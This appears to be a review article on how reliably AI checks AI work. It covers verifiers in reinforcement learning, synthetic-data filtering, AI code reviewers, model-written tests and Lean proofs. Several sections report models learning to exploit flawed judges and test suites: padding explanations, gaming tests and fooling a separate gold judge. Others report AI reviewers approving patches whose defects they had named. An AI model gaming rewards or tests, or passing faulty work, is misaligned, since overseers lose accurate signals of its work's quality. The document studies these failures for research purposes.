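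*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) repeated this comparison from identical starting models. The models learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. A judge's flaw matters when the model already produces the wrong answers that the judge accepts often enough to be rewarded for them, and accuracy tests don't measure how often it does. The models learned to exploit the judge only on hard problems, where honest attempts rarely earned a reward. The researchers had planted the faulty answers in the starting models to make the effect visible, so their runs don't show how often models learn to exploit a judge in ordinary training.

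The most exact comparison of a verifier's score with the true score during training comes from *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026). Models explained why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request, and a program could calculate exactly which facts had mattered. One verifier checked only whether the cited facts were enough to justify the decision. When a model was trained on that verifier's score, the score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, citing about eight facts when only three mattered. Training on the true score for the same number of steps raised it to 0.871. Training on the verifier's score did some harm in all ten repeat runs, though the amount varied widely.

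But a language model judge did no harm in the one run that used one. Harm was predictable from how often a verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high or too low. The researchers had measured both before training began.

### Which errors spread

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can exploit a verifier's error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one study they cover, a Qwen model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In another, a verifier that wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word brought accuracy down to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier. Not every model tolerates random errors, however, and a Llama model collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed. Nearly all of this research tests small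 Qwen models on mathematics, so the findings may not apply to large models doing other work.

A model can also learn a verifier's false rejections and extend them to new questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Judges accepted too many wrong answers at their normal setting, so the researchers made them stricter. In a training set of 750 questions, one strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers about capitals of former states. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the 187 such capitals it had known, including the capital of the Roman Empire, though none of these questions had been in its training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it still knew most of them.

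To confirm the cause, they took a milder set of verdicts and changed only those twelve. The model refused 5% of the questions about capitals when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem, because a model trained with random rejections stops giving about as many answers it knows, but across all subjects.

By contrast, the model memorised each wrongly accepted fact for its own question, and almost nothing carried over to new questions. Rewards for the form of an answer, such as its length, did carry over. This fits the other experiments. A model can reuse a lesson only if it can recognise where the lesson applies, either from the kind of question or from the shape of its own answer. It can apply "long answers pass" or "avoid questions about old empires" to many new questions, but a single false date is useful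 only for the question it answers.

### What the countermeasures achieved

Developers can retrain the verifier, keep a second one hidden, use several, or base the verdict on something a computer can run.

Retraining a verifier helps when the new labels come from outside the models. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, updating a learned verifier with the results of running the programs raised the true score of its choices from 0.154 to 0.306 over ten rounds. With an unchanged verifier, the score fell to 0.125. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, retraining a judge on known exploits cut false acceptances during training from an average of 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen before. But a fresh search found new inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

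Retraining a verifier on a model's latest outputs can make the verifier worse, as Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*. Suppose an answer must have the right format and the right content, and one verifier checks only the format. A team monitors it by measuring how often it scores a fully successful answer above a failed one, counting ties as half. Even a perfect format checker ties when the failed answer has the right format, so if a share *q* of failures do, its result is 1 − *q*/2. In an experiment with school mathematics, *q* rose from 0.16 to 0.96 as the model mastered the format, so a perfect checker's result fell from 0.92 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The team might conclude that the checker is broken and retrain it on the latest outputs, which contain hardly any format errors to learn from. When Cieślak and Łubiński did this with a verifier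 for heart-trace reports, it got worse at catching the faults it was meant to catch. Keeping old failures in the training data prevented this.

A hidden verifier, whose scores are not used as a reward, can reveal a gap between the first verifier's scores and actual quality. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o this way, and Stroebl and colleagues used larger test suites. A hidden verifier doesn't prevent the gap, and it can miss it if it shares the first verifier's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models trained on a judge that reasons before deciding also learned to fool the separate "gold" judge meant to measure true quality.

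Adding judges did little, for the same reason it does little in ordinary voting. When Yue and Vance used a majority of five judges, the panel still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former capitals, and the trained models still lost at least 85% of the category. Combining different kinds of verifier worked better. Huang and colleagues first compared each answer with the known one by fixed rules, which almost never accept a wrong answer but reject about 14% of correct ones because of how those answers are written. A model then reviewed only the rejections. This raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 57.3% and increased training time by about a quarter. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model verifier helps most where answers are hard to compare by rules. Huang and colleagues also trained with a verifier that gives its verdict without first writing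 out its reasoning, and its scores stayed within 0.004 of the true ones throughout.

Executable checks have the best record. In one method that Gupta and Joshi review, the model's majority answer earned a reward only if it passed a formal proof checker. The resulting models averaged 35.4% across nine benchmarks, almost the same as models trained with the correct answers (35.6%). A reliable verifier helps less when it is used only occasionally. Substituting one for a flawed verifier at every tenth training step made learning slow rather than stalled, but preventing a collapse required the reliable verifier at every second step.

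Even when the verifier is a program, passing it shows only that an output met the program's tests. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that training on a formal verifier's results raised the average reward from 0.022 to 0.581. The paper cautions that this measures success with the verification pipeline, not necessarily with the original tasks.

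### Filtering a model's training data

Verifiers also filter the model-written examples used to train later models. Repeated training on unfiltered output can amplify a model's errors until its quality collapses, and filtering is the usual defence. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) and Sheen and Zhou's *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) analyse when filtering works. Both use a simple statistical model in which the generator estimates unknown quantities and the verifier discards estimates that look wrong.

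Suppose a generator is estimating a number whose true value is 10. Its guesses centre on 6, and the verifier, whose own estimate is 9, keeps only guesses between 8 and 10. Retraining on the kept guesses improves the generator greatly, moving its centre to between 8 and 10. After more rounds the centre settles at 9, because the kept guesses are then spread evenly around it. A generator that started at 9.8 would also end up at 9, so the filter harms a generator that is already better than its verifier.

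A stricter filter does not fix this, because it only pulls the guesses closer to the verifier's own belief. Sheen and Zhou prove that tighter filtering does not always reduce the final error, although a sufficiently tight filter does shrink the generator's initial error by a constant factor in each round. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) similarly finds that, for real code, strict filtering by tests can remove correct but unusual solutions that are useful for training, and that a softer filter that allows some failed tests can work better. The paper calls the verifier's limit on data quality a "verification ceiling".

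A filter also passes on any faults that its verifier rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 1.2% of the examples in a training set, written by another model, had gamed their tests. Two of the six models trained on it began gaming tests within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Filtering the examples by whether they actually solved the problem removed the effect. Filtering by the original tests would have kept every example that gamed them, because those examples had passed.

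## How many software faults do AI reviewers catch?

AI checking is easier to measure in software than in most fields because many faults are eventually discovered. A program crashes or a customer complains, an engineer writes a fix, and the project's history keeps a record. Researchers can then go back to the change that introduced the fault and test whether an AI reviewer would have caught it. Several groups did this in 2026, and in their headline results the AI reviewers caught between a fifth and almost three quarters of the faults.

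### What counts as a catch

Much of this spread comes from the standard each study used. Some studies use human comments. If a colleague reviewed the hotel's rounding patch and only asked for a clearer variable name, an AI reviewer gets credit for complaining about the name but none for pointing out that autumn guests will overpay. Other studies use bugs that people later confirmed. Once guests have complained and engineers have traced the overcharge to the patch, the AI reviewer gets credit if its review mentioned the fault. A study can also give the reviewer patches known to be wrong and ask for a verdict. Only the verdict counts in this test, so a reviewer passes if it rejects the patch over the variable name and fails if it describes the overcharge but approves the patch.

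Only the last method measures a false acceptance rate. Agreement with human comments is the weakest guide to faults because, as Yang and colleagues point out, human reviewers make trivial complaints and miss valid points that an AI reviewer may raise.

### Finding bugs that people confirmed

Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench, which has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two large private code collections at one company. In half the open-source tasks, a human reviewer had spotted the bug and the author had fixed it before the change was merged into the shared code. The researchers used a language model to remove comments about style, naming and other matters that weren't bugs.

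The bugs in the other half had escaped review. The researchers traced each one by taking a later pull request that fixed a reported fault and finding which earlier pull request had last changed the same lines. This method can identify the wrong change, such as one that only reorganised the code, so Claude Opus 4.8 checked whether the earlier change had introduced the fault. The researchers inspected 40 of the benchmark's bugs themselves and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have found, so even a perfect reviewer might score only a little above 90%.

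Each AI reviewer received the project as it stood at the time, with all later history removed and no hint that the change contained a bug. It listed its findings in order of severity, and it counted as catching the bug if one of the top five described it. Three model judges from different developers decided by majority whether a finding matched the bug. The researchers also labelled 40 of the reviews, and their agreement with the judges was 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judging a match is much easier than reviewing code, because the judges already had a description of the bug and only had to compare it with the finding.

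| Reviewer | Bugs people found before merging | Bugs people found after merging | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | $1.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | $0.13 |

Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs across both kinds, while Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, caught 47.7%. Developers have released stronger models since.

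The 64.2% is the more useful figure, because it covers bugs that human reviewers had let through. The bugs found before merging are probably easier, since somebody noticed them by reading the change. The paper also estimates that people alone would catch 50% of the bugs, and people together with the best AI reviewer 82.1%. People score 50% because half of the benchmark's bugs are, by definition, ones they caught, and the combined figure adds the 64.2% of the other half that the AI reviewer caught. The 50% therefore doesn't measure how often human reviewers catch bugs in general. The benchmark also can't include bugs that nobody has found yet, which are likely to be harder for an AI reviewer too.

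On the private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%, apparently meaning percentage points. One reason is that only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the open-source ones, but this difference explained only a fifth of the gap. Yang and colleagues suggest that private code also depends on specialist knowledge that was not in the models' training data. A company with a large private codebase should expect results closer to those on the private code than to 71.9%.

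### Which bugs they miss

The odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times higher when it was visible in the changed lines than when finding it required reading other files, knowing the project or running the program. Reviewers also did worse on larger changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file. The odds of catching a severe bug were nearly twice those of catching a minor one.

Reviewers had about half the odds of catching a fault when the pull request fixed a bug. Yang and colleagues suspect that the reviewer concentrates on whether the fix works and pays less attention to what else it breaks. The hotel's patch is this sort of change. A reviewer could confirm that spring guests now pay for two nights without considering how the patch affects autumn guests.

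When the reviewers missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. The six strongest models opened that file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent about three quarters of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code. Running code can settle questions that remain open after reading it. In one task, Opus 5 installed the tools needed to build the project and proved that a required file was missing from the published program.

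Some reviewers relied too much on what the author had written. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated the intended behaviour, which the code didn't implement. In another, from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it. Anthropic's advice to hide the generator's reasoning from the reviewer would not entirely prevent the Selenium mistake, because code comments are part of the change under review.

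Combining reviews, whether from one model or several, caught few additional bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol caught about 57% of the open-source bugs in a single review. Combining three of its reviews raised this to 61%, and combining reviews from three different models gave 60%, but each approach cost more than three times as much. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive list of findings raised its share to 63% and cost slightly less than the original review. The same request did not help Opus 5, which already wrote longer lists.

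### Asking for a verdict

Shen and colleagues used their 90 Django patches to measure how many faulty changes would get past an automatic gate. CRBugBench can't show this because its reviewers aren't asked to accept or reject anything. All 90 patches had passed the ordinary tests of SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were wrong by the researchers' corrected labels. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three *effort* settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the project and write and run their own tests, but had no internet access. The researchers publicly registered their hypotheses and analysis for Opus before its main reviews began. The results for the two smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku, are exploratory.

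| Model | Wrong patches accepted: low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct patches rejected at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2 of 35 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 3 of 35 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 4 of 35 |

The models did better at higher effort settings, though Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium. At low effort, they approved some patches after very little checking. Whenever a model skipped its step-by-step reasoning, it approved the patch.

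Even the best setting, Opus at high effort, is a weak filter. About 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests fail the stricter tests. If Opus reviewed all the patches that pass the benchmark's tests, 8.8% of those it accepted would still be wrong.

Adding a second Claude model would also catch fewer of the remaining wrong patches than its error rate suggests. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their errors were independent, both would accept about 13 of the same patches, but they both accepted 21.

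The real rate of false acceptance may be lower than the table shows. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original problem report may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks, so accepting them could be reasonable. Without those 32, Opus at high effort accepted 8 of the remaining 23 (35%), and its improvement over low effort was no longer statistically significant. Only one model, Opus 5.5, judged which patches belonged in the 32, and it was also one of the reviewers under test.

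Opus 5.5 also wrote the analysis code, computed the statistics and drafted the paper, which the researchers then reviewed. The label corrections came after the reviews had finished. The original labels lead to the same conclusions, although Opus's false acceptance rate is 55% with them instead of 72%. Two of the three authors belong to Trust My Bot, whose coding tool uses a review gate like the one tested.

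Django is public, so its official fixes may be in a model's training data. Given only the problem reports, Opus reproduced every new line of the official fix for 38 of 67 problems. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for these problems, compared with 31% for problems whose fixes it reproduced in part. It may have accepted patches because they looked like the fix it had memorized, or the patches for these problems may have been harder to review. It therefore isn't safe to assume that the results would be worse on private code.

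### Noticing a fault and passing it anyway

Across all nine settings, the reviewers approved wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews they named the defect in their comments. Shen and colleagues did not establish why the reviewers approved patches after naming the defect. The reviewers may have decided that the problem report didn't require the behaviour in question, which would be a fair reading in some of the disputed cases.

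This helps reconcile their results with CRBugBench. At high effort, Opus rejected 30 of the 55 wrong patches and named the defect in 22 of those rejections. It also named the defect in 14 of its 25 approvals. If a mention were enough, as in CRBugBench, Opus would have caught 36 of 55, or 65%, almost the same as Opus 5's 64.2% on bugs that had escaped human review. The models and bugs differ, so the close match is partly luck, but the choice between counting mentions and counting rejections clearly matters. A mention can be enough if an engineer reads the comments, but not if a program reads only the verdict and merges the patch.

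### Why other benchmarks report a third or less

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced faults from the SWE-bench collection back to the pull requests that introduced them. It tested four models on 174 of these pull requests, both with a single review and with the model repeatedly criticising and revising its own review. Revision raised every model's detection rate by 3 to 13 percentage points, but the best two systems still found only about a third of the known faults.

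They also tested Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, which found 8.1% of the defects even though 78.0% of its comments counted as useful. A reviewer can make many sensible suggestions and still miss the one fault that will break the change, so a team that chooses its reviewer by how useful the comments seem could make a poor choice. The 78.0% is also generous, because the three model judges were instructed to dismiss a comment only if it was really annoying or unhelpful. The judges mostly agreed on which systems were better, but gave noticeably different scores for the same comments.

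Differences in the defects, models and tools can explain the gap between one third and 71.9%. All the defects in Pereira and colleagues' benchmark were found after merging, like those in the harder half of CRBugBench. The four models they tested were also older or smaller than CRBugBench's top-scoring models, and had no tools for exploring the project or running code. GPT-5 mini, which was tested in both studies, found 33.7% of the defects in Pereira and colleagues' benchmark when allowed to revise its review, and 33.4% of the bugs found after merging in CRBugBench. The tasks and tools differed, so the exact percentages shouldn't be compared too closely, but there is no sign that the two benchmarks conflict on this model.

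Human comments are the standard in c-CRAB, the benchmark that Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, built from 184 pull requests. They avoided comparing the wording of reviews by turning each human comment into a test:

1. A language model writes a test that fails on the original code and passes once the author has dealt with the comment.
2. The AI reviewer, which sees neither the human comment nor the test, reviews the original code.
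3. A coding agent revises the code using the AI reviewer's comments.
4. The test runs on the revised code. If it passes, the AI reviewer gets credit for raising the same issue.

Four review tools each passed between 20.1% (Codex) and 32.1% (Claude Code) of the 234 tests, and 41.5% of the tests were passed by at least one tool. Human reviewers scored 100%, but only because the researchers had discarded every comment that didn't lead the coding agent to pass the test.

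Many of these failures do not mean that the tool missed a fault, because 192 of the 234 tests check the source code for a particular change. Only 42 check what the program does when it runs. In one case, a human reviewer warned that a database field might run out of space and asked for one with no length limit. Claude Code noticed the same problem but suggested a higher limit, so the revised code failed a test that checked for the unlimited field. Three of the four tools each passed 38.1% of the 42 behaviour tests, which is better than their overall scores but still low.

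Zhang and colleagues read 92 of the tools' comments themselves and judged 84% useful. They conclude that AI and human reviewers tend to raise different concerns. This difference is a good reason to use both, but it makes c-CRAB a poor measure of how many faults an AI reviewer would miss.

### AI reviewing AI on GitHub

The strongest evidence on how often AI reviews AI-made code comes from GitHub's public records. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents between January 2024 and April 2026. AI tools reviewed 248,641 of them (8.8%). The number reviewed each quarter rose from fewer than 100 at the start of 2025 to roughly 80,000 by the third quarter.

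In 84% of these cases, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. GitHub's Copilot did this most often, reviewing its own work in 96% of the Copilot pull requests that had any AI review. One product can run several models, so the reviewer may not have been the model that wrote the code. Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q left about 60% more comments on average on their own pull requests than on those from other products. This is only weak evidence against leniency, because the pull requests differed in size and kind, and a small number with many comments accounted for most of the difference. The study has no record of which pull requests contained faults, so it can't show whether the reviews were accurate.

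AI-written code often has no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in popular projects. It found no recorded review for 61% and only AI reviewers for most of the rest. By its count, a person reviewed 16%. However, some projects record few reviews of any kind. In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, people reviewed 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of people's comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written code.

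Developers ignore much of what AI reviewers suggest. Zhong, Noei and colleagues found in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) that developers in 300 open-source projects adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) gives a higher figure, 36.4%, for CodeRabbit, based on how developers responded to its comments. Neither figure measures accuracy, since a developer may ignore a correct warning or accept a pointless change. Nearly all the AI reviews in the 300 projects were of human-written code. Only 928 of the 278,790 review conversations began with an AI reviewing AI-written code, and in 94% of those an agent was reviewing its own work.

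A lower merge rate is also hard to interpret. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, report that projects merged 45.2% of AI-written pull requests with only AI reviewers and 68.4% of those with only human reviewers. They attribute the gap partly to irrelevant AI comments, because most of the abandoned pull requests in the AI-only group had few comments about serious problems. But they did not examine the comments on the merged pull requests, which may have been just as irrelevant. The gap could also arise because pull requests that interest no maintainer receive only automatic comments and are never merged.

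Later repairs are a better sign of what review missed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged AI-written pull requests needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human-written ones. Apart from the code itself, the information available at the time of merging barely helped predict which pull requests would need a fix.

In the company where staff had to double their output, He and colleagues found no such excess. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-written pull request than after other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The comparison doesn't show whether a fix repaired the earlier change or something unrelated, so it is weaker evidence than the 30-day figure. Neither study separated changes reviewed only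 by an AI from those a person had read.

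## Are tests and formal proofs independent if a model wrote them?

Running a test and checking a formal proof are both mechanical, so the code's style and comments cannot sway the result as they can sway an AI reviewer. But someone has to choose the test's inputs and expected outputs, or state the theorem to be proved. If the model that wrote the code also does this, the same misunderstanding can end up in both the code and the test or theorem.

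Suppose the hotel asks its coding model to test the new rounding rule on the autumn weekend, when a two-night stay lasts 49 hours. The model could write this:

```python
from math import ceil

def nights(hours):
    return ceil(hours / 24)

def test_autumn_weekend():
    assert nights(49) == 3
```

The model chose the input that the engineer forgot, but it worked out the expected output by reading the function. The function divides 49 hours by 24 and rounds up to 3 nights, although the guest stayed two. The test passes now and will fail only when someone corrects the function.

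### Tests written after faulty code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how often this happens. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten programs for each task in three collections of Python problems. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, dropped those that failed more than half of the reference tests, and chose the hardest remaining fault for each task.

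Each model then wrote tests both in a conversation where it had apparently just written the faulty program and in a fresh conversation with only the task description. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected 25%. Every model did better without the code, by 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points.

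Detection improved because the models could not see the faulty program, not because the conversation was fresh. When the researchers put both the description and the faulty program into a fresh conversation, detection was 13.2 points lower than with the description alone, about the same drop as when they continued the original conversation. Removing the description as well lowered detection by only another 1.9 points, so the models had been taking their expected outputs mainly from the code. Asking them to reason step by step or to verify their tests did not close the gap. With the verification questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests, but these still found fewer faults than the tests it wrote from the description alone.

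Teams often judge a set of tests by its *coverage*, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. Coverage was between 95% and 99% for both ways of writing the tests, so it did not reveal the difference between them. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) similarly found that coverage can help compare models' tests if the code the models saw was correct, but is unreliable if that code may already contain the bug (*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*).

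Even the tests written from the description missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers had chosen hard faults, which lowers both detection rates. But a model that writes tests without seeing its code may also misread the task in the same way it did when it wrote the code.

### Why capable models repeat the bug

A companion study by the same three researchers, *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), examined real bugs in 318 functions from open-source Java projects, each with the developers' later fix. One function was meant to check whether two pieces of text contain the same characters, even if the program stores them in different kinds of object. The faulty version treated "abc" stored in one kind of object as different from "abc" stored in another. A model that saw this version wrote a test requiring the wrong answer.

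In the study, a *misguided* test is one that passes on the buggy code and fails on the fixed code. Eleven models wrote tests from each version, two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. On average, 3.84% of the tests were misguided when the models saw the buggy code and 0.46% when they saw the fixed code. The share that exposed the bug was 2.98% with the buggy code and 8.51% with the fixed code. These shares are small because most tests check behaviour that the bug doesn't affect.

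The models that wrote the most bug-exposing tests from correct code also wrote the most misguided tests from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two counts. This is partly because some models write more tests, but the correlation was still 0.72 when comparing shares of tests instead of counts. A model that is good at working out what code does will write correct expected outputs when the code is right and incorrect ones when it is wrong. These models date from 2025. Their successors are better at reading code, but that may not solve the problem.

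### Good inputs, wrong expected outputs

Models are better at finding an input that makes a program go wrong than at determining what the program should have done. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected 73,785 faulty programs written by five models. They discarded 43,272 because almost any test would expose the fault. From the rest, they kept the fault that was hardest to detect for each task, which left 6,066.

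High-coverage sets of model-written tests triggered between 32% and 39% of the faults, depending on the measure of coverage, meaning that the faulty program and a correct one gave different outputs on at least one test. But the tests detected only 1% to 2% of the faults, because their expected outputs did not expose the wrong behaviour. Having models write the expected outputs from the task description, without seeing the code, raised detection by about 6.6 percentage points on average.

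Model-written tests also miss many mistakes that people make. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gathered 1,840 programming contest problems with an average of 37 wrong submissions each. Models wrote 50 tests per problem, many of them invalid. The valid tests often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong submissions, and they caught every wrong submission for fewer than 10% of the problems. But the models' own solutions passed these tests easily. The researchers found that people's errors are much more varied than models' errors, which cluster in a few patterns.

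For AI-written code, the clustering matters more than the missed human mistakes. If models tend to overlook the same cases, their tests are likely to miss the cases their code gets wrong. Tests designed around human mistakes may not fill the gap. Hamidi and colleagues found that the artificial faults engineers use to evaluate tests do not behave like models' faults.

Writing more tests helps only up to a point. Some systems avoid wrong expected outputs by running a known correct program on random inputs. Even then, the tests overlap in what they catch. If one test has a chance *p* of exposing a fault, and the results of different tests have an average correlation ρ, Ma and colleagues estimate that detection levels off at

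1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>1/ρ</sup>.

With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the chance of catching the fault is at most about 88%, however many tests the system runs. A hundred independent tests would miss the fault fewer than three times in 100,000. The calculation uses the same reasoning as Kohli's effective number of votes, since any number of tests with this correlation is equivalent to at most 1/0.05, or 20, independent ones.

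The model's tests caught more errors when it had information from people. When Ma and colleagues gave the model both correct and incorrect human submissions to analyse, its tests caught 90.6% of the incorrect ones, but they caught every incorrect submission for only about a third of the problems.

### Benchmark tests that are too weak and too strict

Human-written tests can also be poor evidence if people wrote them for another purpose. The tests in SWE-bench Verified come from the projects' pull requests, where developers wrote them to confirm one fix, but the benchmark uses them to grade every other attempt at the same problem.

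*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program, using a method that accepts only text. The official fix converts the password to text first. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

To find such gaps, the researchers had a language model write tests for relevant lines that the existing tests never ran. They then had a model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the original tests. If a patch also passed the new tests, they used it to write further tests that would reject it. This strengthened the tests for half of the benchmark's 500 problems. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8%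 to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

A model wrote these tests too, but they have an advantage over the hotel's test because the system checked them against the official fix, which the project's developers had accepted. The system kept a new test only if the fix passed it, so it would discard a test that expected the wrong output.

That standard can be too strict, because an official fix does things that nobody asked for. Yu and colleagues' summary of the Django request, for example, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. The team read the tests for all 500 problems and, in 53 of them, repaired tests that were too closely tied to the official fix, but other such tests probably remain. Shen and colleagues used these stronger tests to label their Django patches. Besides the 32 wrong patches whose requests may not have required the tested behaviour, their model found 14 unclear cases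 and only 6 in which the request clearly required that behaviour.

The 19.78% is therefore probably too high. Neither set of tests is reliable by itself, because the original tests accept patches that break on unusual inputs, and the stronger ones reject some patches for differing from a fix that the patch writers never saw.

### What a proof checker establishes

A test covers only the inputs that somebody chose, but a formal proof can cover every possible input. Formal verification has three parts: a specification, a proof that the code meets it, and a program that checks the proof. In Lean, a system that mathematicians and programmers use for this, the checker is a small *kernel* that confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic and from what came before.

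The kernel checks only a proof's steps, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote them. This makes proofs unusually well suited to AI. If a model tries thousands of bad proofs, the kernel will reject them all, whereas a model judging thousands of wrong answers will eventually accept one.

The kernel is software and can have bugs. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, notes that Lean has had a *soundness bug*, a flaw that can let the system accept a proof of a false statement. Checking the proof again with independently written software reduces this risk.

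A more ordinary danger is that the proof establishes something other than what its author claims. A tool called comparator deals with part of this problem. For example, a project on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, addresses a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős and states its theorem in a short separate file. Comparator confirms that the much longer proof establishes exactly that statement, using only Lean's standard assumptions. A reader who trusts the tool can read the short file and ignore the proof.

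How much reading this saves depends on the project. *Why Lean?* (2026), a set of notes, cites an estimate that people who trust Lean and its main mathematical library can skip 95% to 99% of a Lean project's proofs, leaving 20 to 100 times less to review. They still have to read the statements and definitions, where an error would do the most damage.

The Xena post recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, and by mid-November nobody had systematically tested that code. Three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is consistent with Lean catching such errors, but three papers with one kind of error are too few to conclude much about the other 719.

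### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The clearest case of trust moving from the author to the checker came the same month. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of on-off switches meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting of *n* switches takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that any algorithm's running time on the hardest cases grows at least as fast as 2<sup>*cn*</sup>, for some fixed *c* above zero. On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had refuted the hypothesis by finding faster algorithms, and both supplied Lean proofs.

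Without such proofs, confidence in a result like this depends on experts reading the argument, which can take a long time. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) gives the example of László Babai's algorithm for deciding whether two networks are the same, in which another mathematician found a serious error after 14 months. The first version of OpenAI's paper was so hard to read that a team spent ten days rewriting it. Yet within two days of the announcement, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false, though he had not verified the proof.

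The kernel had checked the steps, so what remained for people was to read the statements. In OpenAI's case, the theorem in Lean differs from the one in the paper. As Popular AI (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, both give a running time of 2 raised to some power, but the power in the Lean theorem is larger:

| | Growth of the exponent | Falls below *n* for good once *n* passes |
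|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paper | *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*) | 65,536 |
| OpenAI's Lean theorem | *n* (log log *n*)² / √(log *n*) | 2<sup>65,536</sup> |

The last column uses base-2 logarithms and ignores constant factors, so it shows only the scale of the difference. The second number has almost 20,000 digits. Either bound refutes the hypothesis, which concerns growth as *n* increases without limit, because both exponents eventually become smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*. But someone relying on the sharper bound could not cite this Lean proof for it.

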